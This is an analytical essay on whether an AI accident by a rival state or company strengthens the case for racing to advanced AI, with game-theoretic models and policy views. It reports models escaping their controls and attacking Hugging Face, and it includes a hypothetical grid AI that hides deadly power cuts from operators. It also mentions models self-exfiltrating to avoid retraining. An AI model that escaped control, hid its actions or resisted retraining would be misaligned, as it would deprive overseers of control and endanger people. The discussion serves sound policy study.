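# The argument that an AI disaster would strengthen the case for a responsible actor winning the race

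## The argument, step by step, and the situation it addresses

An AI accident is serious harm that an AI system causes without anyone intending it. Many people in AI policy expect that a bad enough accident would frighten competing states and companies into slowing down together. Others argue that an accident with a rival's system shows that the rival is reckless, so the more careful side (the "responsible actor") must reach advanced AI first. The disagreement matters because of the AI race, in which each side speeds up for fear that the other will get there first. Most writers have the United States and China in mind. Neither government trusts the other's motives or wants to slow down, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026).

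Suppose a company in a rival state sells an AI system for running electricity grids, and three countries on another continent use it. During a cold spell, the system balances the load by cutting power to hospitals and hides the cuts from its operators for four days. Eleven thousand people die. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, lists a grid failure of this kind among the events that could serve as a warning shot, meaning an accident grave enough to change minds about the danger of AI but small enough to survive.

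A minister in a competing state, whose own companies have a lead of about six months, receives two memoranda the following week. The first is a request for money, electricity and faster permits, so that the country reaches far more capable AI before the rival does. The second is a proposal to approach the rival immediately about joint restraint, meaning limits that both sides would observe. She could try both. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, takes roughly that view in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. He worked to keep the American lead, and he calls diplomacy essential because the competition is so intense. But a limit that binds the rival will also bind the minister's own companies, so sooner or later she will have to put one proposal ahead of the other.

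### The six premises

The memorandum for speed depends on six premises.

1. The rival's conduct caused the accident. Carelessness by its developers or regulators explains the deaths, and not a flaw that any developer would have missed.
2. The rival will be as careless with more dangerous systems. It will not learn from the accident, or not enough.
3. Our side is materially safer. The difference has to be large enough to change the odds of a catastrophe, and it has to concern the relevant kind of care, above all alignment (whether an AI system pursues what its developers intend).
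4. No agreement will stop the rival in time. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the usual reason in September 2026: "we don't have trust and we can't verify", as Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes him.
5. Our arriving first prevents the harm the rival would do. The usual mechanism is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in capability large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that this would take a very sudden jump in military capability, since other states could keep pace with a gradual one, and that the system would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence.
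6. The extra speed does not use up our safety advantage. Fear of a rival's decisive lead could drive otherwise responsible actors to cut corners, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), and officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind.

The minister learns something about the rival from the accident itself, but nothing directly about how careful her own companies are, what they would do if they won, or how they behave in a hurry. She needs other evidence for premises 3, 5 and 6.

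Katzke and Futerman give the example of a state that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligent system. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, and it considers that outcome equally bad whether China loses control of the system or uses it to dominate. A state that cares above all about its own survival will then build, even though doing so carries a 10 percent risk to humanity. Premise 6 is in effect the assumption that haste will not raise that risk above 20 percent.

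The example also shows that the argument from recklessness can sway only someone who thinks a careful rival's victory would be bad but bearable, and a careless rival's victory much worse. A state that regards any Chinese victory as equal to extinction already had its reason to race, and the hospital deaths don't strengthen it.

### Should race, will race, will say so

Discussions of this argument often fail to separate three claims: that a state should race after a rival's accident, that it will race, and that its leaders will cite the accident to justify what they wanted anyway. The six premises support only the first claim. The second could be true even if the premises are false, because leaders may believe them anyway or may race because voters and generals push them to. Tan predicts that a warning shot will accelerate the race if each side believes itself safer than the other, but he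 does not recommend racing. He wants liability rules and a sharing of the winner's gains to remove the pressure to race.

Separate evidence supports the claim about pretext. Shortly after President Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the company Scale AI, bought a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling him that America must win "the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* treats the advertisement as part of a longer campaign by companies that benefit from the story of a race. *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, goes further and calls the Chinese threat a performance that justifies an unpopular programme. Much of its evidence is polling on how little Americans like AI, which establishes a motive but doesn't show intent.

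A commentary from LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, reconstructs how advocates of a race used a rival's success as a reason for speed. In its account, they argued that r1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, showed that China was not really behind, and that the United States therefore had to race harder. If advocates now draw the same conclusion from a rival's failure, a sceptic may suspect that they reached it before considering the evidence. That suspicion does not by itself show that the argument is wrong, since a rival can be both close behind and careless, and a politician with poor motives can still be right.

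An AI disaster could also serve as a pretext for restraint. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want to halt the development of superintelligence. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It*, they recall that some American officials already wanted to topple Iraq's government before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and then used the attacks as a pretext. They suggest that politicians might similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, provided that people in government have prepared for it.

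### Whose accident, and whose race

The premises describe an accident caused by the rival. When the minister's own side causes one, premise 3 is harder to defend, and the rival can use the whole argument against her. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as OpenAI confirmed in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). For Beijing this was a rival's accident, yet two Chinese responses departed from this argument. *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’*, a commentary in the state newspaper Global Times, treated the danger as one that developers in every country face. Eric Xu of Huawei, in remarks reported in Mint's *AI race*, took the American trouble as a sign that China was behind. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter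 such risks, and said that its makers might need to speed up in order to "also feel the risks".

Sometimes nobody knows at first whose accident it is. According to Willison (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without being able to identify the model, and OpenAI acknowledged its part five days later, on 21 July. Those were two companies in the same country. Between hostile governments, it could take much longer to establish whose model was involved, and until then the minister cannot apply premise 1. She may not even know that it was an accident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks, and the channel planned by Washington and Beijing would have to handle that distinction. If an adversary attacks with AI during a crisis, the public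 gets angry at the adversary rather than the technology, according to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. An accident that looks like an attack would probably have the same effect.

Companies race too, and the argument works differently for them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories competing for commercial leadership, each of which gains from arriving early and bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. In the paper's illustrative calibration, the racing laboratories get through the period of fastest progress in 18 months, and a common rule on research would extend that to 69 months. If one laboratory holds back in the model, the others don't slow down, because each still gains as much from speeding up. A government can impose a common rule on the companies in its territory, but no authority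 can impose one on the United States and China, so premise 4 is easier to defend for states than for companies under one government. Premise 3 is harder to defend when "our side" is several firms, because the claim has to hold for whichever of them arrives first.

### Two games

How much premise 4 requires depends on what the two states want from each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both prefer joint restraint to a race. In an assurance game, also called a trust dilemma or stag hunt, each side likes joint restraint best but will race if it doubts that the other will hold back. The assurance game payoffs below come from Katzke and Futerman. The prisoner's dilemma differs only in that a state that races while the other holds back gets 12 instead of 2. The minister's payoff comes first in each cell.

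| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Minister restrains her side | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| Minister races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Assurance game | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Minister restrains her side | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| Minister races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the minister gets 12 points rather than 10 by racing against a restrained rival, and 1 rather than 0 by racing against a racing one. She therefore races in both cases, as does the rival, and each gets 1. In the assurance game, she still races if the rival does, but racing against a restrained rival would lose her 8 points. Joint restraint and a race are then both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do.

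In the assurance game, the minister's best choice depends on *p*, the probability that the rival restrains itself. Restraint gives her 10*p* on average and racing gives her 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so restraint is better when *p* exceeds 1/9, about 11 percent. This threshold is sensitive to the payoffs. If joint restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, *p* would have to exceed one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing gives her 12*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 11*p*, which is more than the 10*p* from restraint for every value of *p*. Reassurance therefore can't make restraint the better choice, and an agreement has to change the payoffs, for instance through penalties.

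The two models disagree about how much a lone winner can expect to gain. Katzke and Futerman's estimate is low because a race could start a war, end in loss of control, or give whoever runs the winning project dangerous power at home. Someone who trusts the responsible actor to win safely will estimate a higher value, and an accident might raise or lower the estimate. Sacks's complaint about verification applies to both games, since Katzke and Futerman also expect verification to give states the confidence that an assurance game requires.

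Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes the heads of AI companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma. In an interview reported in Gardels's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, he adds that two of them have said they want to stop but will do so only if everyone else agrees. Their position fits either game, because players in a prisoner's dilemma also want a binding agreement. Telling the games apart would require knowing whether they would stay stopped if the others had stopped and nobody was checking.

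Both tables assume that the minister's choice doesn't affect the rival's. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the objection that if a rival is determined to race, a state that races too adds little danger and makes the rival's dominance much less likely. They take no position on the case where a rival is certain to race whatever happens. But they deny that real rivals are like that, and think that a state makes its opponent substantially less likely to race by holding back.

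### Whether warning shots change minds

The minister's second memorandum draws on a common expectation that a disaster would lead governments to regulate AI. NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports that one head of an AI company told Russell that a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, the Soviet nuclear accident of 1986, was the best case, "because that would get governments to regulate". Others hope for a smaller incident. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* thinks it would be enough to catch a model clearly copying itself off its developer's computers.

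Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a warning would be clear or that people would draw the right lesson from it. They write that NASA's engineers could trace the probable causes of the 1967 Apollo 1 fire because they understood every component. AI companies cannot trace why a model misbehaves, and instead retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect any survivable disaster to come from a fairly weak AI, because a superintelligent one would not leave survivors a chance to respond. The public might then blame something other than the pursuit of superintelligence. If a terrorist made a plague with AI, for example, the companies could answer that the world urgently needs a better AI to defend against plagues. They compare this with COVID-19, which drew the whole world's attention to dangerous pathogens. Research that makes viruses more lethal was still continuing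 largely without restriction in August 2025. One case from another field cannot establish how governments would treat AI, but it counts against the idea that a large enough shock is sufficient to bring about restrictions.

People might also recognize the disaster late or misunderstand it. In the grid example, hospitals would report separate failures for days, and engineers would suspect faulty equipment or sabotage before anyone suspected the software. People who had never heard why an AI system might hide its actions would have little reason to see anything more than a bad product. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists conditions for an effective warning, including that people attribute the harm to AI, that the harm turns them against further development, and that a workable policy is ready. The essay applies most of these conditions to pandemics, military uses and cyberattacks,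 and concludes that an effective warning may quite plausibly never come. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* counts the Hugging Face incident as a warning shot that caused international concern but still received too little attention.

The forum post *Preparing for a warning shot* is more hopeful. It points out that developers now replace their models often, so a model that expects to lose its goals in the next round of training might try clumsily to escape while people can still stop it. On this view, warnings are more likely than Yudkowsky once thought, and too little work goes into preparing for ambiguous ones.

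Most of this debate concerns whether people will notice the danger, but the argument for getting there first assumes that they will. The Soviet satellite Sputnik shocked the American public in 1957, and few misunderstood it. Less than a year later Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, and by 1959 the annual budget of the National Science Foundation had tripled, according to *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*. Sputnik was a rival's success and killed no one, so it is an imperfect guide to an accident. But the minister with two memoranda may likewise understand the event and fully believe that these systems are dangerous when she signs the one for speed.

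## The case for getting there first after a rival's accident

The minister would have trouble finding the argument of her first memorandum in print. The best-known advocates of a Western lead in AI based their case on Chinese power and the speed of the technology, before any serious AI accident had happened. A prominent warning that China will cause such an accident does not call for a race. A strong case for speed after a rival's accident has to combine arguments from people who would not all accept the conclusion.

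### A lead that pays for caution

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people, until the company fired him in April 2024. That June he released a book-length manuscript, *Situational Awareness*, in which, according to Kannegieter (2024), he claimed that "the free world's very survival" was at stake.

Aschenbrenner thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people, could arrive as soon as 2027. As the forum post *Summary of Situational Awareness* explains, AGI would then take over AI research and produce vastly superhuman systems about a year later. Those systems would speed up every branch of science and technology, giving their owner a decisive military advantage. In the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail", he compares this with the Gulf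 War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with better technology routed a large Iraqi army while losing few of its own troops. He considers China a serious competitor and fears that its victory could make a totalitarian world regime permanent.

Aschenbrenner calls controlling much smarter systems an unsolved but solvable problem, and he thinks things could easily go wrong while AI is rapidly improving itself. Developers will need time at that stage, and in his view only a lead can provide it. A country two years ahead could stop for six months of extra alignment research and still be eighteen months ahead. If it were only two months ahead, the same pause would put its rival four months in front, and Aschenbrenner expects that it would not pause at all.

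This gives the minister an answer to the objection that speed uses up a safety advantage (premise 6). Haste is less dangerous while AI systems are fairly weak, so a country can hurry now to gain time for caution later, assuming it does then slow down. It can also lengthen its lead without hurrying. Aschenbrenner complains that American laboratories treat security as an afterthought and are practically giving their key secrets to the Chinese Communist Party. Better protection against theft would hold China back without requiring American companies to skip any tests.

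He has little hope for a treaty between near-equals, because if a few months of secret work could decide the race, each side would fear that the other was about to break the agreement. He would offer China a deal once the American lead was beyond doubt. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. On this plan, the minister can sign the memorandum for speed now and keep the second one until the rival knows it has lost.

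Aschenbrenner therefore asserts premise 4 (no agreement will come in time) and premise 5 (arriving first prevents the harm), and he accepts premise 6 if the lead is large. He gives less support for premise 3, that our side is materially safer, because his main charge against Beijing is tyranny and he doesn't think American laboratories are ready either.

His argument does not begin with an accident, so its connection to one has to be inferred. If the country in second place is careless as well as authoritarian, being overtaken by it is worse. A close race is also worse, because it would put pressure on a developer that was already cutting corners without that pressure.

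### Amodei's coalition, and his change of mind

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made a related proposal in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He suggested that a coalition of democracies seek "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one) on powerful AI", as quoted in *The Hopium Wars* by Max Tegmark, a physicist who criticizes the plan. The coalition would secure its supply chain, build quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and would share the benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better by accepting the same bargain than by competing.

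The proposal rests on premise 5 and on a version of premise 3 that concerns political values more than technical care. Amodei trusted democracies with powerful AI and expected dictatorships to use it for repression and conquest. His argument, like Aschenbrenner's, doesn't involve an accident. A minister could still add one, since a state whose power grid has just killed thousands of people abroad will find it harder to stop its customers and allies from joining such a coalition.

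By September 2026, Amodei wanted companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he explained that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that in six to twelve months, a similarly misaligned swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the whole internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

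OpenAI is Anthropic's closest competitor, so Amodei could have used its accident to argue that the more careful company had to win. He wrote instead that it would be a mistake to dismiss the incident as one company's failure, in effect rejecting premise 1 for this case. Similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and he wanted every leading developer to behave as if the attack had been its own.

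Amodei did not extend the same treatment to China. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes him as writing that projects associated with the CCP "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Amodei adds that even if they escaped those risks, they would be able to dominate democracies militarily. He asserts premises 2, 3 and 5 here without citing a Chinese accident. Bauschard, a writer on education and AI, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks the danger of a Chinese lead has been asserted more than demonstrated. He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a somewhat better model would lead to military domination.

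Amodei concludes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. To protect that lead, he backed limits on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and stronger measures against the theft and unauthorized copying of models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also wanted democracies to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, so he accepts premise 4 only in part. His argument closely resembles Aschenbrenner's, since both men see a lead as something to use for safety, and by September 2026 Amodei thought it was time to use it. He argues that a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

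In a second essay, published on 30 November, he wrote that halting AI development was infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarizes his reply to the objection that China will catch up: America has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

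### How much caution a lead can buy

This argument depends heavily on the size of the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. That is longer than the lead, so either the lead has to grow or China has to slow down when the United States does.

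ChinaTalk gives some reason to expect that China would also slow down if American companies did. Chinese companies learn from American models and reuse methods that American laboratories have already proven. Without that help they would be thirteen to fourteen months behind, and if American companies released new models more slowly, the Chinese would have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that limiting American laboratories' computing power or automated research would probably shrink the United States' lead but not eliminate it.

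David Sacks draws a different lesson from a similar figure. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes him as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China" and adding, "So really, every month counts." President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Kumari (2026) in *AI slow down*. If the winner takes everything, a month of caution looks like a major sacrifice. Sacks and Amodei both want the lead to last, but Amodei treats it as something to use rather than just protect.

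Anthropic argued for a larger lead in a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028. It called for tighter controls on chips and on the copying of models, so that democracies would have "a commanding lead by 2028" and could avoid a close race with the CCP. Anthropic sells American AI, so it also profits from such policies. Its reasoning still follows from Aschenbrenner's, because in a close race neither side can stop to check its work without risking falling behind.

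Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks no realistic lead would be enough. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, believe making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. They want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard for an international agreement. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race anyway, they would want the United States to resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead.

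The argument from a safety lead works best for someone who believes that alignment needs some extra months, or perhaps a year or two. If alignment needs ten years, the lead will run out long before the work is done, and if it needs no extra time, the minister can't cite safety as a reason for wanting a longer lead. She can learn little from a rival's accident about how long a careful developer would need.

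### The claim that China is prone to accidents

Neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei says much about why a Chinese developer would be more likely to cause an accident. Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the Center for a New American Security made that case in "China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe" (Foreign Affairs, 2023). They begin with Chernobyl, because early observers of the Cold War feared a nuclear exchange and few imagined that the period's worst nuclear disaster would happen at a power station. Drexel and Kelley think people discussing the AI race make a similar mistake when they concentrate on weapons and neglect accidents.

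They consider China an especially likely place for an AI catastrophe because its government combines great technological ambition with a lax attitude to risk and poor crisis management. As evidence, they cite past industrial disasters and officials who hid bad news when openness might have limited the damage. They argue that such secrecy makes each disaster worse and keeps other developers and regulators from learning about the failure in time to prevent the next one.

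These claims support premise 1, that the rival's conduct explains the accident, and premise 2, that the rival will be as careless again. They also support premise 3 to some extent, since they imply that China is more accident-prone than some other country. Drexel and Kelley's argument is the only one here that centers on accidents. But they recommend that Washington work to reduce the danger of a Chinese accident and prepare for one, not that it build dangerous systems sooner.

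Their evidence supports racing only when combined with premises 4 and 5. A Chinese laboratory that hides its failures today will presumably keep hiding them after an American laboratory builds superintelligence, unless the Americans can then stop it, offer a safer alternative or defend everyone else against its mistakes. Aschenbrenner's decisive advantage would let them do one of these things, but a six-month lead in ordinary commercial products probably would not.

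### The case that speed itself is safer

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues for reaching AGI quickly but does not argue that any particular side should win. Her chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. She thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments know something powerful is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got or what they intend to do with it. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply uncertain about each other. Getting through such a period faster would leave less time for a fatal misjudgement.

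AGI could then help prevent wars. In Kreps's account, it would mainly be a prediction tool that governments could use to estimate how a rival would interpret a blockade or how much damage sanctions would do. Several governments could build such tools separately and agree only on how to test them and present the results. If their forecasts roughly matched, a misunderstanding would be less likely to cause a crisis.

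Kreps assumes a moderate degree of openness. Governments would need to see a rival's test results, figures on computing power and other signs of progress, but not its code. She admits that this creates a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that discloses its work may lose ground to one that doesn't, and she mentions that China might prefer secrecy. She expects disclosure to come in small steps, since even rivals want to avoid a catastrophic miscalculation.

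Her argument bears on premise 6, because she denies that more speed must mean more danger. It does not support the other five premises, and she objects to treating AGI as "a secret weapon for whoever gets there first". She discusses accidents only in answering a possible objection, that a false output from an AI model might set off an escalation if officials trusted it. She replies that armed forces that test such systems earlier will have procedures for dealing with their errors.

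The minister could add that a rival's accident makes the uncertain period more frightening, which gives her another reason to get through it quickly. In the grid example, however, the rival's government may have learned of the power cuts no earlier than anyone else, and the openness that Kreps requires was missing. Kreps also places full AGI fifteen to thirty years away, while Aschenbrenner thought it possible by 2027. If he is closer to the truth, the uncertain period will be short anyway, so there is less to gain from shortening it. Miles Brundage, who wrote the next chapter of the same collection, rejects the whole approach because he thinks competition already leads developers to cut corners and expects the results to get worse as the systems improve.

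### Founders who trusted themselves more

Companies were making a similar argument before governments took much interest. In a forum post, Tegmark describes people who believe superintelligence is inevitable and conclude that their own group had better be the one to build it. Several founders have said something close to this themselves.

In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. In that case, he thought, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, which the two men helped found that December. Altman states premise 4 bluntly and hints at premise 3, but his reason is distrust of a powerful competitor, and he mentions no accident at Google.

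OpenAI recognized in its 2018 charter that the argument can also require a company to give way. It promised to stop competing with and start helping any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to AGI before OpenAI did. The promise follows from the founders' position, because if the aim is for a responsible developer to arrive first, it shouldn't matter which one does.

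Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems, and in July he announced his own AI company, xAI. He said then that he would still pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but did not think a pause was realistic, and so would try to build it well. He argued that an AI which wanted above all to understand the universe would have reason to keep humanity around, because people are interesting. His reasoning combines premise 4 with a technical theory of why his AI would be safer, and does not involve an accident.

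Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start their own company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei explains why. He believed that the risks of AI depended heavily on the choices of the people who built it, and that a careful company could make the whole industry safer. It would publish its safety methods for others to use, and competitors would copy its good practices to attract the same staff. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and explicitly denies that it means hurrying to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

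This version replaces premise 5 with the more modest claim that Anthropic only has to influence how its competitors build AI, not prevent them from building it. Amodei says it can do so even from second place, though less powerfully. He also admits a "real tension", because a company at the front has more influence but speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz goes further and says that Anthropic encourages its competitors to race by racing to superintelligence itself to improve standards. Michael Froman of the Council on Foreign Relations raised a simpler doubt when he interviewed Amodei, saying that a cynic would call the company's talk about its mission a form of marketing.

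The founders illustrate a problem with relying on premise 3. Altman wanted an alternative to Google, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later wanted an alternative to OpenAI. Each group could sincerely believe it was the most responsible, and each added a competitor to the race. David Tan uses the term "saviour premium" for the extra reason to deploy first that comes from such a belief. If one of these companies had an accident, it would seem to confirm what the others already thought of that company.

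### What the accident adds

The minister's advisers can now add the hospital deaths to the memorandum arguing for speed. The accident gives them the most new material on premises 1 and 2. Before it, they could cite only China's general record or the character of its government. Now they may be able to name a test that the developer skipped, or a regulator who approved the system without one. If the rival's government denies the failure or punishes the engineers who reported it, the advisers have some evidence that it will not learn from the accident.

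The accident seems to strengthen premise 3 because it lowers the minister's opinion of the rival, which makes the gap between the two sides look larger. It may also make her own companies' systems safer, if the companies study the failure and correct the same flaw before it kills anyone.

The advisers have a better argument for premise 4 than the usual complaint that the rival lies. The grid software hid the power cuts from its own operators. A government that didn't know what its companies' systems were doing cannot reliably promise what they will do next, even if it is honest. On this view, an agreement would require more control over those systems than the rival has turned out to have.

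Premise 5 becomes more vivid, because the harm that a careless winner might do is no longer hypothetical. It may also become easier to satisfy. The three countries that bought the grid software need a replacement, and if the minister's companies can offer a safer one soon, they will prevent some accidents without any decisive strategic advantage. That is a good reason to hurry with reliable grid software, but a weaker reason to hurry towards superintelligence, which is what the money and electricity requested in the memorandum are for.

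The effect on premise 6 depends on what the rival does next. If it withdraws its systems and spends months repairing them, the minister's lead grows from six months to perhaps nine or ten, and her companies can use the extra months for safety work. But then she has less need to speed up, because the accident has already given her the longer lead that speed was supposed to provide. If the rival carries on as before, or hurries to restore its reputation, her advisers can say that a careless developer is about to take the lead. The case for speed is most persuasive then, but that is also when her own companies would have the least time to be careful.

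## A formal model of the argument, with numbers

The minister's advisers can defend each premise separately, but she has to weigh the premises against each other. She needs to know how much safer her side must be to justify hurrying, and how likely the rival's restraint must be to justify waiting. Tan, a finance scholar at the American University of the Middle East and Macquarie University, has built a model of the race that helps answer the first question and, with one addition, the second. In the May 2026 draft of his preprint, he treats AGI as an investment that either of two states can make, and works out when each would rather make it than let the other do so.

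### Why the size of the disaster cancels out

In the model, the first state to deploy AGI ends the race. Four quantities determine what each side can expect:

- *V* is the prize, meaning the value of AGI to the state that wins.
- *I* is the cost of building and deploying it.
- *D* is the loss that each side suffers if the system is misaligned and causes a catastrophe.
- *p* is the chance that a deployed system is safe.

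In the two games described earlier, *p* was the chance that the rival would restrain itself. From here on, that chance is *q*.

If the winner takes the whole prize, the state that leads can expect

*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

and the state that follows can expect

−(1 − *p*)*D*.

The follower spends nothing and wins nothing, but it still suffers the catastrophe. A state decides whether to lead by subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's. The catastrophe term appears in both, so it cancels, leaving *pV* − *I*. The state therefore prefers to lead whenever the prize *V* is larger than *I*/*p*, however bad the catastrophe would be.

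Suppose *I* is 10, *D* is 100 and *p* is 0.8. Leading is worth 0.8*V* − 30 and following is worth −20, so the state deploys if the prize *V* exceeds 12.5. If *D* were 1,000, leading would be worth 0.8*V* − 210 and following −200, and the threshold would still be 12.5.

A state without a rival would compare deploying with doing nothing, which is worth 0. The catastrophe would then count in full, and the state would deploy only if the prize were at least 37.5. Between 12.5 and 37.5, competing states deploy even though they expect to lose, because they expect to lose more by letting the other side go first. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". It grows with the size of the catastrophe, and if *D* were 1,000 it would extend to 262.5.

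His formula for the width of the region has its sign reversed. He writes it as the lower threshold minus the upper one, which is a negative number that falls as *D* rises, and then states that it increases. The correct width, the upper threshold minus the lower one, does increase with *D*, so his conclusion still holds.

The comparison doesn't depend on the size of the loss, but it does depend on *p*, the chance that AGI is safe. If *p* fell from 0.8 to 0.5, the threshold would rise from 12.5 to 20, so a state that came to think AGI less safe would demand a larger prize before deploying it. The mathematics therefore supports a narrower claim than the Lowy Institute's plain-language version of the argument, in which the rational move is "to ignore the risk".

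Tan contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff. A state that refrains from a nuclear first strike can expect to survive if its enemy also fears retaliation, so waiting is worth about 0, and a more destructive war makes attacking less attractive. In the AGI race, as he describes it, waiting protects nobody, but that holds only if the rival will deploy when the minister doesn't and a catastrophe hurts a bystander as much as the state that caused it.

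The grid failure violates the second condition because it killed nobody in the minister's own country. If the deploying state lost 100 in a disaster and a bystander lost only 40, most of the loss would no longer cancel, and the threshold would rise from 12.5 to 27.5. The cancellation therefore applies much better to a worldwide catastrophe than to a survivable accident that might warn of one.

As evidence for the model, Tan points out that the race between China and the United States accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning about extinction. But the race would also have accelerated if governments had simply disbelieved the warnings. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) provides some independent theoretical support. In its model, competing firms race once the market is large enough, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected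 value for them.

### The saviour premium

So far both states have been equally safe. Now suppose the minister believes that a system from her own side would be safe with probability *p_self* and one from the rival with probability *p_rival*, which is lower. If she follows, she faces the rival's risk of catastrophe instead of her own. Leading is then better than following by

*p_self* × *V* − *I* + *D*(*p_self* − *p_rival*).

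The last term is the saviour premium. The catastrophe no longer cancels, and it now counts in favour of deploying, because she thinks that her going first makes it less likely. Her threshold falls to

[*I* − *D*(*p_self* − *p_rival*)] / *p_self*.

Before the grid failure, she thought both sides had a 0.8 chance of deploying a safe system, and her threshold was 12.5. If the failure lowers only her estimate for the rival, to 0.75, the saviour premium is 5. This offsets half the downside of deployment, so the threshold drops to 6.25. If she lowers both estimates to 0.75, there is no premium and the threshold rises to 13.3. The same failure can therefore halve the smallest prize for which she would deploy or slightly increase it, depending on how it changes her estimate for each side.

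She could also conclude that the accident is strong evidence about the rival and slightly weaker evidence about her own companies. That would not slow her down. If her estimate for the rival falls by five points and her estimate for her own side by four, the threshold is 11.8, still lower than before the accident. With these numbers, the accident makes her more cautious only if her confidence in her own side falls by at least 89 percent as much as her confidence in the rival.

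The premium also grows with the size of the catastrophe. With *D* at 100, a safety gap of ten percentage points reduces the threshold to zero, so she would deploy a system with no value just to prevent the rival from deploying one. With *D* at 10,000, a gap of a tenth of a percentage point has the same effect. Tan concludes that the people most worried about extinction have the strongest incentive to race, if they think their rivals are less careful. Nobody can measure a developer's chance of avoiding catastrophe to a tenth of a percentage point, so for very large losses the decision depends on a difference too small for any evidence to establish.

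These results explain why Tan expects a warning shot to speed up the race when each side thinks itself safer. If the two sides consider themselves equally safe, the disaster may raise their estimates of *D*, but it won't change their thresholds. He thinks a warning shot would slow the race only if it was bad enough to make governments adopt liability rules or share the prize.

His remedies can be worked out with the same numbers. A planner who counted both states' losses would deploy only for a prize above 62.5. A state would use the same threshold if it had to deposit 200, twice the loss from a catastrophe, and would forfeit it for deploying an unsafe system. Guaranteeing the follower 40 percent of the prize would also produce that threshold. These figures assume that the two states consider themselves equally safe. With a saviour premium of 5, the deposit would have to be 225.

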